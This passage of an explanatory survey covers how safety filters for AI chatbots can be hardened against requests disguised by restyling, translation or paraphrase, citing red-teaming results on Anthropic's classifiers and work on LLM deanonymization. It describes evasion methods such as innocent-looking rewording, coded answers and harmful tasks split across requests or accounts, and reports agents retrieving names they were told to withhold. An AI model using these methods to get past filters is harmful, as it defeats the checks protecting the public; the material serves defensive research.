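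### How many styles to hold out

A builder has to keep whole styles out of training to measure how well the classifier handles unfamiliar rewriting. Held-out texts in a style the classifier has trained on are an easier test. Related styles should go on the same side of the train/test split, because training on one kind of archaic English may make another kind easier to classify.

The texts also need to be split into training and test sets by content. HaloGuard 1.0 puts a prompt, its harmless counterpart, and all its rewrites and translations in the same set. Otherwise, the classifier could be tested on a request it had already seen in another wording, and could recognize that request without having learned to detect harm regardless of style.

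A few held-out styles prove little. Suppose a classifier passes on all m of them. If they are a random sample of the styles that users might try, the share of styles on which it would fail could, at 95 percent confidence, still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

Suppose a classifier withstands every held-out style in a test, and those styles were drawn at random. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of all styles that would defeat it is then 53 percent with four held-out styles, as in the test by Pinneri and Louizos, 26 percent with ten, and 14 percent with twenty. The true uncertainty is greater because users choose styles that work rather than choosing at random.

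A builder can use the same ten styles for testing and training by rotating which one is held out. The builder trains ten versions of the classifier, each without one of the styles, and tests each version on the style left out of its training. The final version then trains on all ten. Fine-tuning Sangfor's filter took about six hours on eight processors, so ten extra versions at that rate would take about 60 hours. The builder should keep two or three further styles out of every version until all the other choices have been made.

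### When to stop

Ming and colleagues have a written rule for ending a round. They deploy a new version of the filter if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If the score on the new threat is below 90, they generate new training data. Otherwise, they train the filter further, concentrating on its errors. After a second failure, the staff take over.

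A fixed rule like this stops a builder from declaring success whenever a score looks good, but its conditions could be stricter. Separate limits for missed harmful texts and flagged harmless ones would be better than an F1 score. The rule also has no condition for styles outside the training data. If misses on the trained styles keep falling while misses on held-out styles level off, more examples of the trained styles probably won't help, and the builder needs new styles or a different classifier.

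The limit of 5 points applies to each round separately, so small losses could add up to as much as 30 points over six rounds. Comparing each candidate with the version from before the first round, as well as with the previous one, would reveal such a decline. It did not happen at Sangfor, where the average score on six public benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8.

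## Detecting or removing the rewriting before classification

A builder can add a step before the classifier instead of retraining it. This step either detects rewritten texts or tries to undo the rewriting. Authorship researchers have mostly tried detection. Undoing the rewriting is more useful for a harm filter, because a text can show signs of rewriting without being harmful.

### Detecting disguise by hand

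Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, used texts by 68 writers who had done the tasks of the 2012 experiment. They trained a support vector machine on 707 features to sort the texts into ordinary writing, obfuscated essays and imitations of McCarthy. The F1 score was 89.5 percent for the obfuscated essays, 85 percent for the imitations and 96.6 percent overall. The overall score overstates how well the classifier detected altered writing, because it weights each class by its size and about 87 percent of the texts were ordinary. A version with nine simple features scored 89 percent overall but detected only a third of the obfuscated essays.

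The classifier may also have learned to recognize the writing task, since the obfuscated essays were all about neighborhoods and the imitations were all third-person accounts of a day. Afroz and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the classifier did as well without topic words and relied mostly on function words. But the function words that became more common with obfuscation were "I", "my", "there", "are" and "you", which anyone might use more when describing their own street. The best signs of imitation included "she", "he" and "her". The 2019 replication collected both disguised and undisguised essays about neighborhoods, and comparing those would be a fairer test.

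The detector did much worse on other kinds of disguise. It caught 57.1 percent of the winning entries in two contests for imitating Hemingway and Faulkner. It also flagged 14 percent of the posts on "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog that an American, Thomas MacMaster, wrote in the persona of a Syrian woman, but Afroz and colleagues put that result down to chance. Ordinary authorship attribution was more useful, assigning 54 percent of the posts to MacMaster.

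### Detecting word replacement

Programs that replace words leave a different kind of trace. In an invented example, "She poured herself a cup of tea" becomes "She poured herself a beaker of tea". The meaning is nearly the same, but few writers would have chosen "beaker". Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, built detectors that look for an excess of such unlikely words. The detectors work in three steps:

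1. A language model, either GPT-2 or BERT, calculates how likely each word is in its context. The result is a probability or a rank, where rank 1 is the word the model considers most likely.
2. The program summarizes these values. One method counts the share of words in each range, such as ranks 1 to 10 and 11 to 20. Another sorts the values from high to low, plots them as a curve and passes the picture to an image-recognition network, which converts its shape into numbers.
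3. A classifier trained on original and obfuscated texts labels the summary as one or the other.

Mahmood and colleagues tested 160 detectors, covering every combination of four language models, two kinds of value, four summaries and five classifiers. They used the essays and blogs on which Mutant-X had been tested, and rewrote them with Mutant-X, DS-PAN and SN-PAN, which moves a text's style towards the average of the collection. The training texts came from five authors and the test texts from five others, so no detector could succeed by recognizing a writer. Originals made up between 84 and 91 percent of each training or test set. A separate test used only rewritten texts that had fooled an attribution classifier.

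| Test set | Rewritten texts | F1, best of 160 detectors | F1, stylometric features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, all rewritten | 47 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Essays that fooled attribution | 30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Blogs, all rewritten | 277 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Blogs that fooled attribution | 113 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The third column averages 0.87, which is the paper's main result. The last column gives results for a detector modeled on the one by Afroz and colleagues, which was evidently much less suited to detecting disguise by a program.

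The 0.87 uses the best detector for each test set, which was a different one each time, so someone who had to choose a detector in advance would probably do worse. Half of the 160 scored above 0.72 on average.

The average error rate also varied by obfuscator, from 7 percent for DS-PAN's texts to 48 percent for SN-PAN's and 72 percent for Mutant-X's. Mutant-X was also the best at defeating attribution. When detection works, an investigator can switch to an attribution classifier trained on that obfuscator's output, which can recover much of the lost accuracy.

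### Detecting fluent rewriting

A language model that rewrites a text tends to choose likely words, so counting unlikely ones no longer helps detect the rewriting. Detectors of machine-written text often look for prose that is too predictable instead. In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues showed that their paraphrasing model, DIPPER, could get machine-written text past such detectors. They proposed a defense called retrieval, in which the company that runs a model stores everything it generates and a checker searches the stored texts for one with a similar meaning. This works only for models whose output the checker can search. In 2024, RAID, a benchmark of more than 6 million machine-written texts from 11 models, included DIPPER's paraphrases in its standard test.

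Harm filters can also use retrieval, by comparing each request with a store of known harmful ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that this comparison missed more harmful requests when words were replaced with synonyms, but the system's overall detection rate stayed high because it had other checks.

Perrone and Romano (2026, *ARB*) ran the most informative recent test, which separates machine rewriting of human text from machine rewriting of machine text. For each of 1,800 human texts, they had four language models each write a new text on the same topic, rewrite that new text, and rewrite the human original. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of the human texts. The table gives the share of machine-written or machine-rewritten texts that each detector caught.

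| Detector | Written by a model | Written by a model, then rewritten by it | Written by a person, then rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

(Two older detectors caught less than 3 percent of every kind.)

RADAR's developers had trained it against paraphrasing, yet it did worst of the three on rewritten human text. That column is the relevant one when a user writes a request and then asks a chatbot to restyle it. The gap between the last two columns may exist partly because the models changed the human texts considerably more than their own.

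The texts in this test were also longer than many requests, since the human originals had 150 to 500 words. Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, tested detectors on single sentences. The best of four specialized detectors distinguished machine paraphrases from human ones with an AUC of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. GLTR, which uses word ranks much as Mahmood and colleagues did, scored 0.46. But it scored only 0.48 on sentences that a model had written without paraphrasing, so its low score may be due more to the short texts than to the rewriting.

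Rewriting machine-written text does not always hide it from detectors. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that a light rewrite by a small model made such text easier to detect, while a heavy rewrite lowered one detector's success from 99.5 to 67.5 percent. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector still caught 95 percent of texts after three rounds of rewriting meant to make them sound human. The rewrites kept only 13.1 percent of the original events, so even the few that evaded detection were mostly poor paraphrases. A rewriter guided by a detector does much better, and according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) can evade even robust detectors.

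### What a detected rewrite proves

Signs of disguise can matter in an authorship dispute even if they don't identify the writer. If someone produces a letter supposedly by a dead relative, evidence that the style is an imitation is a reason to doubt the letter is genuine. Juola (2019), in *Is "Fake" a Writing Style?*, suggests that a detectable fake style may be grounds for suspicion or further inquiry. Even in such disputes, the evidence is weak by itself, since Juola's method labeled 10 to 15 percent of natural writing as imitation.

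Verse, dialect or a chatbot's polish in a request is not evidence of harm. A perfect detector of restyling would be a very poor harm filter, even if harmful requests were restyled more often than harmless ones. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that 20 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones are restyled. Out of a million requests, 200 of the restyled ones would be harmful and 49,950 would be harmless. Blocking every restyled request would stop about 250 harmless requests for each harmful one and still miss 80 percent of the harmful ones.

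Filters that look for improbable text have a similar problem. According to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), such a filter is likely to work only on prompts that people can't read, and code, links and mathematics may set it off.

A detector can still help a harm filter by flagging requests that need further checks. The operator could send those to a larger guard model or to a program that removes the style.

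### Reconstructing the original

Normalization converts an input to a standard plain form before classification. The normalizer may be a language model told to rewrite the text plainly, or a round-trip translation program. Neither helps with authorship attribution, which requires recovering the original wording, because a program that gives every text the same plain style is itself an obfuscator.

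Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, tried to recover the original text from its paraphrase. Training data are easy to make because models can paraphrase a collection of texts. Another model then learns to turn each paraphrase back into its source. In one example, a paraphraser changed "segmenting brain tumors from MRI scans" to "separating brain tumours from MR images", and the inversion model restored the original phrase.

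They used the inversion model to help detectors of machine-written text. A classifier first decides whether a text is a paraphrase. If so, the inversion model writes 100 reconstructions, and the program keeps the one whose style is furthest from the input, on the theory that moving away from the paraphraser's style brings the text closer to the original. The detector then judges that reconstruction. They tested this on Reddit comments, scientific abstracts and film reviews, with 500 human texts, 500 paraphrased human texts and 500 paraphrased machine texts from each source.

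Averaged over seven detectors and the three sources, AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.82. (The 22 percent gain in the paper's abstract is relative to each detector's starting score.) The method also helped when the researchers trained it on abstracts and tested it on reviews, or the reverse. But it depends on the first step, recognizing paraphrases. A recognition method that needed less compute did poorly on the abstracts, where six of the seven detectors then performed worse than with no inversion.

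Human wording was harder to recover than machine wording. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. For machine-written comments, a single reconstruction raised the BLEU score against the original from 0.17 to 0.34. For human-written comments, the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, and a separate measure of style similarity rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. Inversion would therefore probably do little to identify a human author.

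Normalization should be easier for harm filters than for attribution, because the normalizer only has to preserve the user's request, not recover the user's original words.

### Tests on requests to AI systems

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase each request before another model answered it. On two models, this lowered the attack success rate to nearly what it was without an attack. The attacks used text strings tuned by a program, which almost any rewording would break, so the result is weak evidence that paraphrasing would work against changes in style. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless requests.

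In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested normalization on changes in style. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite harmful requests from three collections in 11 emotional or social styles, then rewrite the results neutrally before they went to 16 language models. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, averaged over the 16 models using the paper's figures.

| Collection | Original request | Stylistic rewrite | Rewrite after neutralizing |
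|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

On the first two collections, neutralizing removed 89 and 98 percent of the increase that the styles had caused. On JailbreakHub it removed over 250 percent, leaving the rate below that for the original requests in all 16 models. Removing the added style can't explain that. The normalizer may have stripped out misleading framing that was already in the originals, which would be useful, or it may have dropped some of the harmful content. It's impossible to tell which from the answers alone, because a request that has lost its harmful part also gets a harmless answer.

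GPT-4.1 also wrote the stylistic rewrites, neutralized them and judged the answers in this experiment, so it may be unusually good at undoing its own style and worse at undoing rewrites by people or other models. Panda and Rai did not test an adversary who adapts to the normalizer. They measured models' own refusals, so normalization might help a separate harm classifier more or less.

### Who reads the plain version

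In both experiments, the AI system answered the normalized request. An operator can instead give the normalized request only to the filter and let the system answer the original. This preserves answer quality, since a user who asks in verse may well want verse back, but it makes the normalizer's mistakes more dangerous. If the normalizer drops the harmful part of a request, the filter approves the harmless remainder and the system answers the full original, whereas a system that receives only the normalized request never gets the harmful part.

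### How normalization fails

An ordinary chat model used as the normalizer is likely to drop content often. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) calls it "self-defeating" to ask a model trained for safety to rephrase harmful text, because it refuses or distorts exactly those inputs. HaloGuard 1.0's developers had the same trouble with translation. The filter can flag a refusal for further checks, but a request that the model has softened looks harmless. Machine translation programs don't refuse, but they make other errors, such as the "asing product" in Wang's example.

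The loss also affects requests that nobody has disguised. In the earlier invented example, a classifier caught 92 percent of harmful requests in their original wording, 80 percent in neutral paraphrase and 55 percent in a marked style. Suppose a normalizer turns every request into neutral paraphrase but drops the harmful content from 10 percent of them. The classifier then catches 72 percent of harmful requests, whatever their original wording. This raises the catch rate by 17 points for the stylistic rewrites but lowers it by 20 points for the originals.

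The obvious remedy is to classify both versions and use the higher score:

score = max( f(x), f(N(x)) )

where f is the classifier's probability of harm and N the normalizer. At the same threshold, this catches at least 92 percent of the requests in their original wording and 72 percent of the stylistic rewrites. It also flags a harmless request if either version looks harmful. If each version alone would flag 6 percent of harmless requests, the combination flags between 6 and 12 percent.

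Normalizing can itself cause some of those false alarms. It may reduce a request for a scene in which a detective explains a poisoning to a request to explain a poisoning, so the filter classifies a request the user never made. The normalizer's instructions should require it to keep any framing that affects what the user would receive.

A user can also try to mislead the normalizer, which processes the same text as the classifier and is usually a language model too. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a paraphrasing defense that had stopped every ordinary attack stopped only 37.5 percent of attacks adapted to it. A user can search for text that gets past the normalizer and classifier in combination, so an adaptive test has to attack the two together.

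Normalizing also adds delay, because a normalizer has to write out the whole request again, whereas a guard model can give its decision in a single word. At 100 tokens per second, rewriting a 300-token request takes three seconds, compared with the 27 to 57 milliseconds that *RealGuard* reports for a decision. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes another method that takes even longer. The system first answers the request, a model infers from the answer what the request probably was, and the filter judges that reconstruction. This gives the user less direct control over the wording being judged, but the system has to generate two extra texts for every request before the filter can decide.

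An operator can save time by normalizing only the requests that a detector marks as rewritten, or only those with scores near the threshold. Either choice creates a new way to miss harmful requests. The results for rewritten human text suggest that the detector will miss many fluent rewrites. Selecting by score skips the rewrites that most need normalizing, which are harmful requests that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

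Normalization does have one advantage over training on rewritten examples, because the builder chooses the style of every input the classifier receives. The builder can run both harmful and harmless training texts through the same normalizer and train the classifier on the output. The classifier then always receives the kind of rewriting it was trained on, though this can't help where the normalizer has dropped the harmful content.

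## Adding evidence from the answer and the surrounding activity

A normalizer rewords the request before the filter reads it, but the request is still the filter's only evidence. An operator can also use evidence that a rewriter can't change without giving up what they want. For example, someone who asks for harmful instructions in verse still needs an answer that contains the instructions. In authorship research, the equivalent evidence is the facts that people usually keep disclosing about themselves even when they hide their style.

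### The search for a style of lying

In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan looked for signs of lying that stay the same whatever the lie is about. A program could use such signs to detect deception from style alone. They compared the results of more than 20 studies of emails, dating profiles, hotel reviews, scientific papers and online trolling.

The linguistic signs of deception are inconsistent. Five studies found that liars use "I" and other first-person pronouns more than honest writers do, and four found that they use them less. In a study of company conference calls, deceptive finance chiefs used more words expressing certainty, while deceptive chief executives used more words expressing hesitation. Fake hotel reviews contained fewer negative words than honest ones when the reviews were positive, and more when they were negative.

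How often liars use "I" depends largely on what they are lying about. A fake reviewer has to pretend to have stayed at the hotel and so needs "I", whereas someone lying about an event they never saw may prefer to leave themselves out of the account. One classifier detected fake hotel reviews with 89.8 percent accuracy, but it had probably learned the features of fake hotel reviews rather than those of lying in general.

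Gröndahl and Asokan therefore recommend comparing a text's content with that of other texts. People who post fake reviews often repeat the same claims in several places, and trolls may misrepresent the article they are commenting on. The argument for this approach is that it should carry over to new subjects. Its accuracy so far is unimpressive, with F1 scores between 50 and 80 percent for detectors that looked for repeated content in reviews. Comparing content doesn't reveal a writer's intentions either, and Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that perhaps no analysis of text alone can. They recommend adding data on how users behave, which in one study of trolls worked better than any linguistic feature.

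### Matching people by what they disclose

Language models have made content far more useful for identifying anonymous writers. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched accounts that belonged to the same person. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model summarizes what each person's posts disclose, such as their job, city and interests.
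2. A program turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the candidates closest to the person in question.
3. A language model compares the closest candidates in detail and picks one or none. In the main test, a stronger model then checked the choice.
4. The program ranks the matches by confidence and reports only those above a threshold.

In the main test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They had removed names and links from the forum accounts. In the table, precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, and recall is the share of people the method matched correctly.

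| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, comparing listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then detailed comparison | 54.2% | 45.1% |

People who disclosed more were easier to match. When the researchers linked users of different film forums by the films they discussed, recall at 90 percent precision was 3.1 percent for users with one film in common and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more. In another test, an AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and misidentified 25, at $1 to $4 per profile.

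These recall figures are probably too high for people trying to hide. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they may have been unusually open. The summaries could also mention writing style, although Lermen and colleagues describe content as the main signal.

### Whether a new style would protect them

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, which studies people who use chatbots through a service that hides their identity from the AI company. They used embeddings to match anonymous conversations to users' earlier ones, with a threshold that allowed wrong matches for up to 10 percent of unknown users. They linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 known users of coding agents, and for up to 10 percent of known users in a much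 larger collection of general chats. Rewriting every prompt with StyleRemix made almost no difference.

That test sets a strict standard for the rewriting, because a single linked conversation counts as a failure even if the new style hid all the others. Pham and colleagues also used StyleRemix to give everyone the same formal style, whereas its developers had adapted the changes to each author.

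In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) compared changing the wording with changing the facts. They generated 822 interviews from public information about real people and measured how often AI systems, most with web search, could name the person. The table averages results from 12 system configurations on 143 of the interviews.

| Change to the interview | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
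| Names masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Identifying passages removed | 35.1% |
| Identifying facts replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Paraphrasing made identification harder, but several of the systems still identified about two-thirds of the people. It changed only 1.5 percent of the characters, so a heavier rewrite might have reduced identification further. The paraphrasing may have blurred some facts as well as the style. At least one system had already identified each of the 143 interviews, so every figure is higher than it would be for interviews in general.

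Changing the facts protected people better, but it also changed what they had said. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes the same problem in prompts that identify someone only through context, such as an executive whose spouse works for a competitor. In a test on 20 such prompts, at least 95 percent still identified the person or organization after redaction or rephrasing. Removing the relationships would have made the prompts useless. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li and Li (2026) preserved more of the text's usefulness by masking the risky details and reconstructing the passages around them, but they still had to trade privacy against usefulness.

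Style matters more when the candidate authors all write about similar things. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an agent decide whether a particular journalist had written a news article. Comparing embeddings gave an F1 score of about 0.5, and giving a language model measurements of style raised it to between 0.62 and 0.65. Rewriting the article according to the agent's explanation made the author harder to identify. A writer who wants to stay anonymous may therefore have to change both style and content.

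### Screening the answer

A person who disguises a harmful request is in a similar position to the executive. They can change the request's wording freely, but the answer is useless to them unless it contains the harmful content, so a filter that reads the answer can look for that content directly.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* has one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Anthropic built it to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data starts from a constitution that lists harmful and harmless categories. A language model that was not trained to refuse writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs then paraphrase, translate or disguise these texts, and a model generates further attempts at evasion. The classifiers were generally more robust when their training data included more kinds of disguise.

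Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice called red-teaming. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method of extracting answers to ten harmful questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and none contained more than five answers with detail similar to that model's.

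The two most successful strategies were rewording a question to look innocent and eliciting very long answers. The researchers think that both mostly exploited the automatic grading, because many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, which is another example of the problem of lost meaning.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so its resistance is weak evidence about a filter that a company could use. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unprotected model and needed 23.7 percent more computation. It blocked 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, while the unprotected model refused 14 percent. However, the paid attackers never tried to defeat this version.

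On a sample of the red-teamers' requests, attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time against the model's own refusals, 2 percent with a request classifier added and 0.5 percent with an answer classifier added as well. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two defenses. It did better when the requests used disguises that were missing from the training data. The researchers argue that a new disguise for the request doesn't necessarily make the answer unfamiliar. They also suspect that such disguises led the model to write poorer answers, which looked more suspicious.

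### When the answer is disguised too

A user can also ask for the answer in a disguised form. Further testing at Anthropic found answers in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that wasn't given the request. It also found harmful requests that users had split into fragments and scattered through harmless text.

Disguise makes an AI system less accurate, because the system has to solve the problem and encode the solution at the same time. Two methods of evasion lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. Since one method reduced accuracy much less than the other, somebody may find a method that reduces it even less.

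Small losses matter more when a user needs many correct answers in a row. *Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates this with a 50-step process. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the process succeeds 7.7 percent of the time. If poorer answers lower the chance per step to 77 percent, it succeeds about twice in a million attempts. The calculation assumes steps are independent and nobody can correct a mistake, so it exaggerates the protection.

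*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's 2026 successor, which reads the answer together with the request and the rest of the conversation. The researchers compared three designs of this kind with a system that uses separate classifiers. They counted a breach as serious if a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight harmful questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

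| Design | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

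The counts are too small to show that the new design in the second row is more robust than the design in the first, even though its result looks twice as good. If the two were equally robust, a split at least this favorable to the new design would occur about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three new designs gives 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in 20. This comparison is still rough because the questions, payments and protected models changed between tests.

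The clearer gain is in cost. The final design adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running the AI system, assuming the separate classifiers add about 23.7 percent, as they did in the 2025 version. Red-teamers found one serious breach of the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. But results depend on who does the testing. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the payment program found methods that worked universally against the design in the third row.

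Builders who use open models can also screen answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* checks only requests, but Llama Guard and WildGuard check answers too. One version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the system is writing it.

### Deciding before the answer is complete

Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a filter that waits for the end is too late. The answer classifier in the 2025 system gives a new score after every word piece, and the system stops writing once a score passes the threshold. Since it can't take back what the user has already read, the score that counts is the highest so far:

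score at position t = max( f₁, f₂, …, fₜ )

where fₛ is the classifier's estimate, after s word pieces, that the complete answer will be harmful.

In a test on 10,000 answers to attempted evasions, the system blocked 96.7 percent, including 117 that it stopped only after harmful information had appeared. The software around the classifier can also fail. In the prototype, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one red-teamer appear to have defeated the system completely.

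Training such a classifier is awkward because the label belongs to the whole answer. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50 percent. The probe in the 2026 system avoids this by giving more weight to the positions where it is most confident of harm:

loss = Σ wₜ · error(y, zₜ), with wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

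Here y is the correct label, and zₜ is the probe's score in log-odds, averaged over the last 16 word pieces. If the scores at three positions are −2, −2 and 3, the third gets almost 99 percent of the weight. The weighting therefore barely penalizes the probe for scoring the innocent opening of a harmful answer as innocent, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

### Answers in pieces

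Reading the request and answer together doesn't help if a user spreads a harmful task over many requests, each with a harmless answer. Deanonymization is an example. Lermen and colleagues did it by summarizing profiles, searching and ranking candidates, all of which people also do for ordinary reasons. The researchers doubt that AI companies can detect and block this method.

A filter that reads the whole conversation can catch some of these cases, including the gradual escalation that several red-teamers tried. A conversation's topic is also harder to disguise than its tone. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to pick out high-risk topics such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines only those exchanges.

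An AI agent's activity may contain evidence missing from its answer. Wen and Li told systems not to identify the people in the interviews. The systems withheld the name in 989 of 1,716 runs, but their web searches had already found it in 37 percent of those runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name, yet it had retrieved the right one for 62 percent of the interviews. An operator who screened only the final answers would have missed this, so the filter should also check the agent's searches and their results.

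A user can start a new conversation for each piece, so an operator would need to combine evidence across all of an account's requests, much as Mosteller and Wallace combined evidence across words. Suppose ten requests are each twice as likely to come from someone assembling harmful instructions as from anyone else. One of them only doubles the odds, but all ten multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent. If one account in 100,000 belongs to such a person, the ten requests raise the probability that this account does to about 1 percent. That might justify a human review of the account, but not closing it. Real requests also aren't independent, since a chemistry student asks many related questions too.

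Published error rates for account-level review are scarce. Pham and colleagues report that AI companies often require users to register under their real identities and use conversation data in safety decisions. The researchers do not report how much misuse this detects.

A user can also spread the pieces over several accounts. Pham and colleagues tried grouping anonymous conversations by author, and scored the groups from 0 to 1 on how pure and complete they were. Their methods scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random grouping. An operator could probably use such methods to link some of one person's accounts, but would also link strangers who work on similar things and take anonymity away from people who had done nothing wrong.

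## Setting the threshold without blocking innocent writers

A filter that flags harmless text penalizes people who have done nothing wrong. Hardening the filter against rewriting can make these errors more common for people who write unusually, because the unusual writing in its training data may come mostly from harmful examples.

### How an unusual style comes to count as harm

Suppose a builder adds harmful requests in verse until they make up 3 percent of the harmful training examples, while only 0.1 percent of the harmless examples are in verse. In that data, verse multiplies the odds of harm by 30. A classifier that learns this ratio will do well on the training data but will tend to flag harmless poems. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a language can become a false sign of harm in the same way if it appears in the training data mainly as a disguise for harmful requests.

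Other features of form can also cause a classifier to flag harmless text. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model flagged harmless requests whenever they began with a phrase typical of evasion attempts. Training for consistency does not reliably prevent such errors, since three of the six guards that Pinneri and Louizos trained became more likely to change a confidently safe verdict when the text was in an unfamiliar style.

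A tester can detect the problem only by putting harmless texts through the same changes as harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues summarize the result as discrimination, the share of harmful inputs blocked minus the share of harmless inputs blocked. This score depends on the choice of harmless inputs. One guard scored 87 points with ordinary harmless requests but only 22 with ones chosen to be difficult.

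### Dialect and non-native English

The best-known early evidence comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which studied tweets that crowdworkers had labeled for toxicity and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. A classifier trained on one collection of these tweets labeled 46.3 percent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. Anyone who compared only overall accuracy would have thought the classifier favored writers of African American English, because it was 94.3 percent accurate on their tweets and 87.5 percent accurate on the white-aligned ones.

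The labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told crowdworkers a tweet's likely dialect, the share of African American English tweets they said could offend someone fell from 42.5 to 33.1 percent. If a harmless tweet is mislabeled, a classifier that flags it is scored as correct, so the 46.3 percent may be an underestimate.

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors of machine-written text on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61 percent of them machine-written, though they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Non-native writers tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their prose more predictable. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12 percent. An operator who uses such a detector to choose which requests get extra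 checks may therefore check non-native writers more often.

Newer measurements show that the effect of dialect depends on the filter. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model translate 2,400 harmless image prompts into five varieties of English. One small open filter flagged 15.6 percent of the originals, 32.4 percent of the African American English versions and 43.8 percent of the Chicano English versions. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell by about half for Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues also added typos to the original prompts until their embeddings had shifted as far as those of the dialect versions. The typos changed the rate by less than half a percentage point, so the filter was reacting to something about the dialects rather than to unfamiliar text in general.

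OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only about 0.2 percent of the harmless prompts, whatever the dialect, but it also missed most of the harmful ones. It caught 30 percent of them in standard English and about 25 percent in Jamaican English. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in 11 languages. They warn that if testers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A filter that recognizes almost nothing in a language will raise few false alarms in it.

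Kim and colleagues nearly removed the gap in false positives by retraining. When they trained a copy of the small filter's network on standard English alone, its false positive rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points. With 1 percent of the training examples in dialect, the difference was about 0.1 points. One percent may not be enough in practice, though. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, no native speakers checked them, and the retrained filter's almost perfect accuracy suggests that the test was easy.

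Dialect tests can also pick up differences in formality. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) examined a widely used set of paired texts and found that the instructions to its translators had changed the formality as well as the dialect. This is a reason to match the pairs on formality, or to include a third version that changes only formality.

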